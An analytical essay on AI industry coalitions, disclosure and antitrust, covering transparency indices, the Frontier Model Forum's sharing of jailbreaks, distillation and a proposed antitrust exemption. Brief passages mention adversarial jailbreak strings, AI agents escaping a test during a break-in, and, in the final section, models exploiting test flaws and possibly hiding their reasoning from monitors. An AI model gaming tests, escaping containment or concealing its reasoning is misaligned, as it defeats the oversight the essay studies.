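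Commercial pressure only partly explains the low scores. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and heavy spending on computing gives them a reason to hide how they use that computing. Yet IBM met every indicator on data, computing and other inputs, and scored 95 overall. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what they are buying, and its model was far smaller than those of OpenAI or Google. A company can therefore disclose this information and stay in business, though one whose main product is a leading model would risk more.

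### Why the measures disagree

The conference studies found that documentation improved over the same years in which companies stopped describing their main models. Both can be true because a company chooses which papers to submit. For example, if a company writes 100 papers in a year, 60 of them with code, and withholds 20 of the other 40, then 60 of the 80 papers it submits have code. Its rate rises from 60% to 75% without it releasing any more code.

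Counts of papers also weight every paper equally. If five of the 20 withheld papers contained the methods most useful to rivals, the count would not distinguish them from the other 15. The company could even keep its total at 100 by writing 20 more papers on less sensitive subjects. Statistics like these would probably miss most of the effect of DeepMind's embargo, which delays papers or withholds a selected few.

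Companies can also report more about safety while disclosing less technical detail. A system card, for example, may describe dozens of tests without giving the model's size. Laws that require safety documents push companies in this direction. The reports can be hard to check. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the index published tests of their models' abilities, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Only IBM provided the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

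A company can also publish the right kind of document too late or with too little information. Google released a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after opening a preview of the model to the public. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which the lawmakers complained that the card lacked substantial detail about outside testing. In a count of companies with model cards, this card would count the same as a system card of more than a hundred pages.

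Finally, companies may be disclosing more to selected audiences and less to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Many AI companies are members of the Partnership, so it had little reason to invent the criticism. None of the measures here covers private sharing, so a company that told governments and other developers more each year could still appear to be becoming less open.

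### Openness and coalition membership

Since 2016, AI industry coalitions have grown, while OpenAI and Google have stopped describing how they built their best models. The Partnership on AI started that year with a handful of companies. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a body for developers of the most capable models, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members' safety reporting also grew over this period, so supporters and critics of coalitions could each cite a trend that favors their view.

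OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and nearly all technical detail about GPT-4 in March 2023, before the Forum was founded, so the Forum cannot have caused either decision. DeepMind's embargo came after Google helped found the Forum, but it also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made language models far more valuable commercially. Competition alone could have led DeepMind to impose the embargo.

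Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem, because the Forum's members are unusually large and build some of the most valuable models, which could affect their openness whether or not they belonged to it. Five members appear in the 2025 index, and all scored in the middle, averaging about 38. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The three highest scorers were outside the Forum, but so were xAI and DeepSeek, which have prominent models and scored 14 and 32.

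The Partnership's founding companies differ from one another even more. IBM scored 95, Google 41, Amazon 39 and Meta 31, while Apple and Microsoft declined to take part. If membership strongly affected disclosure, these companies would probably be more alike after nearly nine years. Membership could still have had a smaller effect. For instance, Meta might have published even less without it.

General trends can also make a rule look effective when it is not. Between 2019 and 2023, four of the five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied introduced checklists asking authors about code, data and methods, and the fifth introduced an optional statement. Documentation improved in those years, but it had already been improving. Progress was faster after a conference made the change in only 15 of 35 comparisons, about what one would expect by chance. A coalition that had adopted publication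 guidelines in 2019 could have claimed credit for the same improvement.

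## Kinds of AI industry coalition and what they require members to disclose

Most AI industry coalitions do not require members to publish anything about how they build their models. Existing disclosure requirements mostly cover narrower matters, such as where an image came from or how fast a computer system completes a standard test. A company can therefore join several coalitions without revealing more of its research.

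### What each kind of coalition asks for

The Partnership on AI includes charities, universities and media organisations as well as companies. It publishes guidance on responsible conduct, and a company can join without promising to publish any research. However, organisations that formally support its 2023 guidance on synthetic media (AI-made images, sound and video) must contribute a case study each year on how they applied it.

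Technical groups tend to set more exact requirements. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains a standard for recording a file's origin. A camera or image generator that follows the standard attaches a signed record to each file, and editing software adds to the record. If an AI company uses the standard, anyone can find out that its product made a picture, but the record does not include how the company trained the product.

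MLCommons, which calls itself a consortium, runs the MLPerf tests of how quickly computer systems train and run AI models. A company that submits results must release its code and describe its hardware, and rival submitters examine the results before MLCommons publishes them. Few coalitions require this much disclosure. But companies choose whether to submit, and the main tests use standard models, so a company can show how fast its chips are without revealing anything about its own best models.

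Groups that support shared technical standards can grow quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which supports standards for AI agents, had 305 members by October 2026, less than a year after its launch. Such groups may be easy to join because a common standard helps companies' products work together and reveals little about any one company.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023, with more than fifty companies, universities and other organisations, to promote open models and open research. The Alliance does not require members to release their models. For example, Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026. A newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, was formed in July 2026 with the stated purpose of safety and security, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

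Companies often promise more disclosure in joint pledges than standing bodies require. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would assess severe risks from their models and under what conditions they would stop developing or releasing a model. They may leave out details that would increase the risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides when these exceptions apply.

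China's AI Industry Alliance combines features of several kinds of coalition. Four government bodies guided its founding in 2017, and a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, runs its secretariat. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the alliance's safety commitments, promising to test their models and be more open about their safety practices. The commitments are voluntary, but companies in China need the government's permission to offer many AI services to the public, so they may find it hard to ignore an alliance the government supports. DeepSeek was already publishing detailed papers about its methods when it signed, so the commitments do not explain that openness.

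A self-regulatory organisation has more power over its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, inspects the records of American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. No AI coalition has such powers yet, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI modelled on FINRA, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027.

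| Coalition | Who belongs | What members must disclose | To whom | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies, charities, universities, media | No research; a yearly case study from supporters of its synthetic media guidance | Public | The Partnership | Reputation |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Nothing; members may share three kinds of safety information | Other members | No known outside checker | No known penalty |
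| C2PA | Technology, camera and media companies | The origin of files, in products that use the standard | Anyone with the file | A programme that tests products | Loss of recognised status |
| MLCommons (MLPerf) | Chip makers, cloud companies, universities | Code and hardware details, from those who submit results | Public | Rival submitters and auditors | Loss of the result |
| AI Alliance | Companies, universities, start-ups | Nothing about their own models | – | – | – |
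| Seoul pledge | Companies that signed | Plans for managing severe risks, with exceptions | Public; more detail for governments | No standing body | Reputation |
| China's AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies and research institutes | Safety practices, from those who signed its commitments | Public, in general terms | No independent checker | No set penalty, but possible official displeasure |
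| FINRA (finance) | US stockbrokers, by law | Records and reports that its rules demand | FINRA and the government regulator | FINRA's inspectors | Fines, suspension or expulsion |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, they and three other companies had promised the White House that they would create or join a body to develop shared safety standards, so the Forum partly fulfilled that pledge. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum had six members in June 2026, according to its executive director, Chris Meserole (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

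Apple is not a member of the Forum. It signed the White House pledge in 2024, but the pledge did not name a particular body to join, and Apple already belonged to the Partnership on AI. Apple also may not qualify, since the Forum describes its members as the organisations at the frontier of AI development and Apple built its latest models in collaboration with Google.

The Forum is a non-profit, but US tax law treats it as a business association, which exists to serve its members' common interests, rather than as a charity. It has a policy against lobbying. Meserole told a House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, but he also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. According to Meserole, the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations.

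The founders had asked the Forum to set up a secure way to share safety information, but members signed an agreement to do so only in March 2025, twenty months after the launch. Lawyers and technical experts from the companies had spent about a year defining what it would cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data
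- threats, such as groups that try to gain unauthorised access to models, and the methods they use
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, attack computer networks or act without human control

The agreement is voluntary. A member that finds a serious flaw may warn the others, but it apparently has no duty to do so.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company could therefore use a rival's warning to block a jailbreak but not to make its model better at selling software. This limit would be hard to enforce for findings that improve both safety and capability, as training on human feedback did, because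 engineers who learn such a method will still know it when they move to other projects.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced in February 2026 that the Forum's members had shared information of all three kinds. It mentioned collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures, which the Forum said had helped companies make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on handling dual-use prompts, which ask for information with both harmless and harmful uses.

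Outsiders can check very little of this. The progress report does not give the number of exchanges or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another warned it. It also does not break down contributions by member, so one or two companies could have supplied nearly everything. Some secrecy is necessary, since a list of jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the share that led to a fix and the typical time to a fix without describing the flaws.

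Meserole's testimony before the House subcommittee adds a little evidence that the sharing channel exists. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a transcript in which the witnesses swear to tell the truth and Meserole then describes the channel. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, so his statement is better evidence than a press release, but it does not establish how often companies use the channel.

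### Why member-only sharing is not publication

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards of several companies' models. If she publishes it at once, attackers can use it before anyone blocks it. If Anthropic first tells the other coalition members in confidence, each can test the prompt on its own models and improve its defences.

In July 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere described one such flaw, in which certain strings of text made models answer harmful requests. They had developed the strings on open models, but some also worked on ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. Their paper let many other scientists study the flaw, which the companies had not fully fixed.

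Sharing details of a flaw only with coalition members is most useful when the flaw affects several of them, they can fix it fairly quickly, and the details would help attackers more than outside researchers. It can also be better to keep a few findings among members permanently, such as test questions that list the difficult steps in making a virus.

Sharing a flaw only within a coalition helps science much less than it helps the members. University researchers cannot check whether a fix works, and they may waste months rediscovering a problem that six companies already know about. The researcher who found the flaw also gets no public credit.

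Developers outside the Forum also do not receive the warnings. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that these include SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and every start-up. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, which would help developers but not give the public or university researchers access.

Sharing information about capabilities carries another risk. If one company tells its rivals that an unreleased model can do something dangerous, the rivals can prepare tests and safeguards, but they also learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. Sharing might still reduce the overall risk if it made the companies trust each other more, but the Forum's published accounts contain no evidence on this.

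### How incident reporting differs

The Forum's policy brief distinguishes information sharing among companies from incident reporting to a government. Companies share information with each other continually, often before anything has gone wrong. An incident report follows a particular event and normally goes only from the company to an authority, because a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

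The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why both can be useful. OpenAI could tell other developers how its agents had escaped from a test, so that they could check their own tests for the same weakness. It could also report the break-in to an authority, which has no product to sell and might have the power to demand changes. Neither step would inform the public unless the authority published what it learned.

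The Forum recommends that governments design the two systems so that telling competitors about a problem does not create a duty to report it. It argues that companies would otherwise share less. This concern is reasonable, because a company that might face a penalty would probably consult its lawyers before warning anyone. But the separation would also benefit the companies, since a regulator might never hear of a near miss that all six members had discussed. A law could address both problems by basing the duty to report on how serious an event is, whether or not the company has told its competitors.

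In July 2025 the US government also announced plans for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with the government. By February 2026 it had no timetable for opening the centre, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that studies national security.

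### Cooperation against model copying

The best-known use of the Forum's channel protects its members' secrets as well as the public. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". This is the companies' term for a competitor training its own model on the outputs of theirs, on a large scale and against their terms of service.

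Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google researchers developed an early form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and developers now often use it to make training data, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the Senate. Apple used it for its latest models in its collaboration with Google. The dispute is about who has permission to distill a model, and companies that sell access to a model cannot easily tell which customers are copying it.

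*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's statement that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer, so a company may have to find links between accounts, such as a shared network or similar prompts.

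Information from competitors helps with this. Suppose a copier opens 100 accounts with each of three companies. One company finds 20 of them and notices that they all connect through the same few servers. If it tells the other two, they can look for accounts that use those servers and may find many of the copier's other accounts. Other useful clues include patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (short codes that let companies check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other).

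These clues about suspicious customers don't reveal how OpenAI trained a model or why one of Anthropic's safeguards failed. The companies shared more of them with each other to keep other developers from acquiring their models' abilities, so not every exchange between members should count as a gain in openness.

Safety is a serious argument for the cooperation. Meserole told Congress that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copy's developer then releases the weights, the original company cannot block misuse. He also said that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones and that distillation had helped reduce the gap to four to six months. A shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare. But Chinese companies also do original research, as DeepSeek's papers show, so distillation cannot explain the whole change.

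The commercial motive is just as clear. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes cheaper Chinese models attracting developers and putting pressure on American companies' prices. A company that cared only about profit would also want to stop copying, so the companies' cooperation against it is weak evidence of how much they value safety. Sharing unflattering findings, such as flaws in their own safeguards, would be better evidence.

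The cooperation was also narrower than some accounts suggested. FDD said the three companies had announced it and would report publicly on the copying, but Bloomberg had attributed its story to people familiar with the matter. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to detect the copying, and that they had not talked about how to stop it.

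To prevent copying, a company may show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because a competitor learns more from the full reasoning than from the final answer. OpenAI did this with its o1 model in 2024 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Hiding the full reasoning also makes it harder for independent researchers to study how the model reaches its answers.

### What competitors may lawfully tell each other

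Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as "per se" violations, which they condemn without considering any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. An injured customer can sue for three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing a case may worry a company's lawyers.

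The table gives a rough guide to the risk of different kinds of cooperation. Courts would look closely at the facts of each case.

| What the competitors do | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a jailbreak and how to block it | Low | Reveals little about prices or plans |
| Share details of accounts that may be copying models | Low to moderate | May reveal customer data or information that companies use to set prices |
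| Describe the abilities of an unreleased model | Moderate | May reveal what a rival will sell and when |
| Agree to stop serving a customer | High | May be an illegal boycott |
| Exchange future prices or costs | High | Makes it easier to fix prices |
| Agree to delay a model's release | High | Resembles an agreement to limit supply |

Meserole's caution is probably due in part to the difference between sharing account details and jointly refusing a customer. Each company can decide on its own to close a suspicious account after a rival's warning, but a court may see a boycott if companies decide together whom to exclude.

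A safety motive may not protect an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, for an opinion on a plan. In 2014 the agencies jointly stated that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and in 2015 Congress made this a legal protection. According to Just Security, the 2015 law does not cover newer AI risks, official opinions often take months, and in late 2024 the agencies withdrew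 their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

The article describes antitrust law as a central reason why AI companies do not cooperate more, though it accepts that rivalry also matters. Its writers had helped develop a proposal to change the law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing routes leave companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. A company that does not want to help its competitors also has a reason to use legal advice as an excuse, so an antitrust exemption might not lead to much more sharing.

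### The proposed exemption

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect cooperation on AI security, and two members of the House introduced it there. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by organisations they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security
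- help in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that makes one of these outcomes likely
- weak security that could lead to any of them, or that benefits one of the four countries

The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, if they first tell the Justice Department which risk they are addressing and what they intend to restrict. They would not have to wait for approval.

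A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that any other purposes were insubstantial. This could be hard for companies that cooperate against distillation. The bill names distillation as a covered risk, but the companies also want to protect their income, and an opponent could argue that this was a substantial purpose. Even if a company proved its case, the government could ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it would probably increase the risks overall.

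The bill's sponsors stress that price-fixing, boycotts and dividing markets would remain illegal. The bill explicitly bans these practices in information sharing but does not repeat the ban for agreements to delay AI. Those agreements would still have to be made solely for safety, though courts might have to decide how much that limits them.

The bill would also keep companies' notices to the Justice Department from the public. Six companies could agree to delay a type of model, and customers, researchers and smaller rivals might not learn of the agreement unless one of the six revealed it. Confidentiality makes sense when a notice describes an unfixed danger, but the bill applies it to every notice and does not require the government to publish even a summary later.

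*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists Google, two AI safety organisations and several conservative research institutes among the bill's many supporters. Supporters also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year.

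In September, AI company leaders publicly discussed slowing down development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that some conversations about safety would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company did not intend to wait for one. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The consumers allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which they say could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

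The plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew of the legal danger. Public support for a slowdown does not prove that the companies agreed to one, and the court has not yet ruled. But the case gives companies a reason to say less in public about their cooperation.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In October the Trump administration dismissed their request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called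 the request a ruse and proposed rules for safety talks instead. These criticisms apply more strongly to agreements to slow development than to warnings about jailbreaks.

Congress had not enacted an exemption when the consumers sued. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of competition experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Guidance would be quicker to write than a law and easier to correct. Companies would learn from it what the federal agencies planned to prosecute, but customers and state governments could still sue them.

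## How joining a coalition could change what a company discloses

Most AI coalitions do not require publication, so if they affect disclosure, they probably do so by changing what companies expect of one another, what companies gain by disclosing, or what their staff consider normal. Much of this depends on whether disclosure becomes a norm.

### What a norm is

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by what people know, expect and prefer. She gives the exact conditions in her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. A rule of behaviour is a norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold two beliefs:

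- enough other people in the group follow the rule
- enough others expect them to follow it too, and may reward or punish them

Some people need the prospect of reward or punishment. For others it is enough that they consider the expectation reasonable.

Bicchieri writes about individuals, but her definition also fits the managers who decide what a company discloses. For example, publishing a system card with every major model is a norm among AI developers if enough managers would do it as long as they believed that most rivals did and that others expected it of them.

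One test for a norm is whether people would act differently if these beliefs changed. In Bicchieri's example of a habit, people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would do so even if everyone else stopped. Similarly, a company that publishes to attract recruits, whatever its rivals do, is not following a norm. Someone who breaks a norm risks gossip, open criticism or exclusion, rather than the formal penalties, such as fines, that come with breaking a legal rule.

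A norm also differs from a shared interest because people may be tempted to break it. A company may gain most by reading its rivals' research and keeping its own secret. Traders on a stock exchange floor, by contrast, are not tempted to abandon their shared hand signals, because a trader who invented her own could not buy or sell.

A norm can exist even when few people follow it, because those who would comply may be waiting for evidence that others will. A coalition could provide that evidence. People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. Bicchieri cites an account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. Similarly, an AI developer could put off publishing a system card by calling an early release a preview.

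### Assurance that rivals will also disclose

Two companies may both withhold research even though each would be better off if both published. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines a similar problem in safety work, which companies may neglect because they fear falling behind. Its method also works for disclosure. In the invented example below, each cell shows company A's payoff first and company B's second.

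| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will disclose. A does better by disclosing if

4p + 0 × (1 − p) > 3p + 2 × (1 − p)

This simplifies to p > 2/3. A withholds if it thinks B is 60% likely to disclose, but discloses if it thinks B is 70% likely to. B makes the same calculation, so both may withhold even though each would prefer that both disclose. A coalition that raised their confidence from 60% to 70% could change the outcome without paying or punishing anyone.

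A coalition might change what a company discloses by asking members to announce their plans or to publish on the same day. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can build trust by being open about their intentions and actions, but that distrust can also lead to more distrust. Bicchieri describes experiments in which people cooperate at first but quickly stop once some players take advantage of the others.

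Assurance works only if members can see whether the others keep their word. They can easily notice when a new model has no system card, but not when a rival withholds a paper they never knew about. A coalition can therefore give better assurance about documents with a fixed form and date than about a general promise to share research.

A coalition can also reduce how confident its members need to be that others will disclose too. If it limited the damage to a company that disclosed alone, raising that company's payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold would fall from two thirds to one half. Confidential sharing might limit the damage in this way. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggested that companies' legal and communications staff may be more willing to approve sharing sensitive safety research with other laboratories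 than with the public. That is plausible, but it would increase sharing among members rather than publication.

### When confidence is not enough

Now suppose a company gets 5 instead of 3 if it withholds while its rival discloses, perhaps because the rival's research is more valuable. By withholding, A gets 5 rather than 4 if B discloses, and 2 rather than 0 if B withholds. A should therefore withhold even if it is certain B will disclose. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had disclosed.

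A penalty for withholding can change A's decision only if it is above 1. If it is above 2, disclosure is the better choice whatever B does. If it is between 1 and 2, disclosure is better only when B also discloses, so A's choice again depends on how likely it thinks that is. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, A should disclose when it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so.

The penalty could be a fine, lost sales, or the disapproval of staff and other researchers. In Bicchieri's account, people who accept a norm of cooperation come to prefer cooperating when others do, so they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. A company whose managers felt this way would value the advantage of secrecy at less than 5.

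According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum group the possible solutions to such problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation, which includes coalitions. No AI coalition can yet fine its members, so a large penalty would probably have to come from a government or from customers.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which can help sustain disclosure. Suppose each discloses until the other withholds, and then withholds for good. A company that withholds first gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. It does better to keep disclosing if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. This may not hold if managers expect a single breakthrough to decide the race. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI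 development more like a game that companies play only once.

### Templates, staff and reputation

Companies may also withhold information because a report takes time to prepare and nobody has agreed what it should contain. A coalition can write a template in which every member lists the tests it ran, the version of the model it tested and the results. This makes reports quicker to prepare and lets readers see what a company has left out.

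A template needs precise questions and readers who compare the answers. If it asks only for a description of safety testing, a company can reply with a few vague sentences. Even precise questions may achieve little, since the AI conferences' checklists had no clear effect on documentation.

Employees can also bring disclosure practices back from a coalition. An engineer who learns how another company reports failed safety tests can suggest doing the same at her own company, and can answer the objection that no competitor does it. But she needs authority over what the company discloses, or the support of someone who has it. Apple's representative on the Partnership on AI's board is a director of AI research, but Apple's head of software opposed the open release of its models in 2025. If a company sends only policy staff to coalition meetings, they may have even less influence on what its researchers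 publish.

A company that joins a coalition may disclose more to avoid looking worse than other members. This works only if customers, job candidates or officials know which companies keep their promises. Askell and colleagues expect most buyers to find it hard to judge how safe a complex AI system is. Buyers may then rely on simpler signs, such as coalition membership, so a company could improve its reputation by joining without disclosing anything more. To prevent this, a coalition could publish what each member has promised and what it has disclosed.

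### Free riding and benefits reserved for members

A company free rides when it benefits from other companies' disclosures without contributing its own. Suppose a coalition has six members, and each can disclose one finding. Disclosing a finding loses a company 3 points but gives every member, including that company, 1 point. If all six disclose, each gets 6 − 3 = 3 points. But a member that withholds while the other five disclose gets 5. If all six withhold for this reason, they all get nothing.

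The coalition could solve this by giving the findings only to members that contribute. A member that withheld would then get 0 instead of 5, so it would do better to disclose and get 3.

A coalition can encourage private sharing more strongly than publication, because it can withhold members' information from a company that contributes nothing, but that company can still read its rivals' published papers. If sharing with members also satisfies staff and officials who want more openness, a company might publish less than it did before joining.

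The full text of the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member that shares nothing still receives the other members' warnings. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests it considers the present incentives too weak.

A coalition can offer members other benefits, such as research money, test data or early access to shared tools. These have to be worth more to a member than the secrecy it gives up, and the coalition must be willing to withdraw them, which may be difficult with a large member. If the Forum excluded Google, for example, it would lose a founder and Google's knowledge of its own models, while Google could continue its safety work alone.

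### Rules that suit the least willing member

A coalition may also require too little disclosure, especially if every member has to agree to its rules. Suppose three companies would publish the results of eight, five and two safety tests on their own. The third company might reject any rule that requires more than two. A minimum of two would change nothing at first, but the other companies might come to see two as normal. If both cut their reports to match, the total would fall from fifteen results to six.

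Bicchieri observes that people who are unsure how to behave often copy the majority because they assume it knows something they do not. Managers who are unsure how much to disclose might follow a coalition's rule for the same reason.

A stricter rule could increase disclosure. If the coalition required five results and all three companies stayed, the third would publish three more than before. If the first continued to publish eight, the total would rise to eighteen. But the third company might leave instead, and a coalition that wants to represent the whole industry may prefer a weak rule to losing a member.

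### How to separate influence from selection

These mechanisms could change a company's conduct, but a rise in disclosure after a company joins does not show that they did. The coalition may have led the company to disclose more than it would have if it had stayed out, or companies that are already becoming more open may be the ones that join (a selection effect). Comparing the company with a similar one that did not join can help to separate these explanations.

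| | Papers in the year before | Papers three years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that joined | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Similar company that did not | 3 | 9 | +6 |

The first company published eight more papers a year after joining the coalition, but the second added six without joining. The estimated effect of joining is therefore 8 − 6 = 2 more papers a year.

This estimate assumes that the first company would also have added six papers if it had stayed out. But a company's output may grow in proportion to how much it already publishes. The second company tripled its output, and if the first had done the same, it would have gone from two papers to six. The effect of joining would then be four papers. Data on how both companies' output grew in earlier years could help show which assumption is more plausible.

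The comparison also assumes that the coalition did not affect the outsider. Suppose the second company published two of its additional papers only to keep up with the coalition's members. Without the coalition it would have added four, and by the same reasoning the first company would have too. The coalition's effect on the first company would then be 8 − 4 = 4, twice the estimate. A coalition that established a norm throughout the industry could therefore appear to have no effect, because outsiders would have changed along with members.

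The comparison also assumes that nothing else affected just one of the companies, such as a new research director who favoured publication. Apple's researchers submitted their first AI paper before the company formally joined the Partnership, so a count that began on the joining date would miss the start of the change. Even if all these assumptions hold, a difference of two papers between two companies could easily be due to chance.

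### A joint paper on reading models' reasoning

AI companies sometimes cooperate on disclosure without a coalition. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and many other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), on monitoring models' written reasoning (the chain of thought). The paper describes automated systems that read this reasoning and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. For example, models that exploited flaws in their tests had sometimes written "Let's hack" first.

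This kind of monitoring can work because today's models have to use written text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and people can usually understand that text. Developers could lose this advantage. A model might gradually stop writing in readable English if it is trained only to reach correct answers, and training it to produce reasoning that looks acceptable might stop it from showing how it reached its answer. New designs might also let models reason without writing anything.

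Korbak and colleagues asked developers to agree on standard tests of how well people or other AI systems can monitor a model's reasoning. Developers would publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding which models to train and release. They said a company should also explain in the system card any decision to release a model whose design makes monitoring impossible. These proposals resemble a coalition's disclosure template, and could give each company some assurance that its rivals were also preserving readable reasoning.

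They did not recommend showing the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, companies might then train models to write harmless-looking reasoning, which could make the reasoning less useful for safety.

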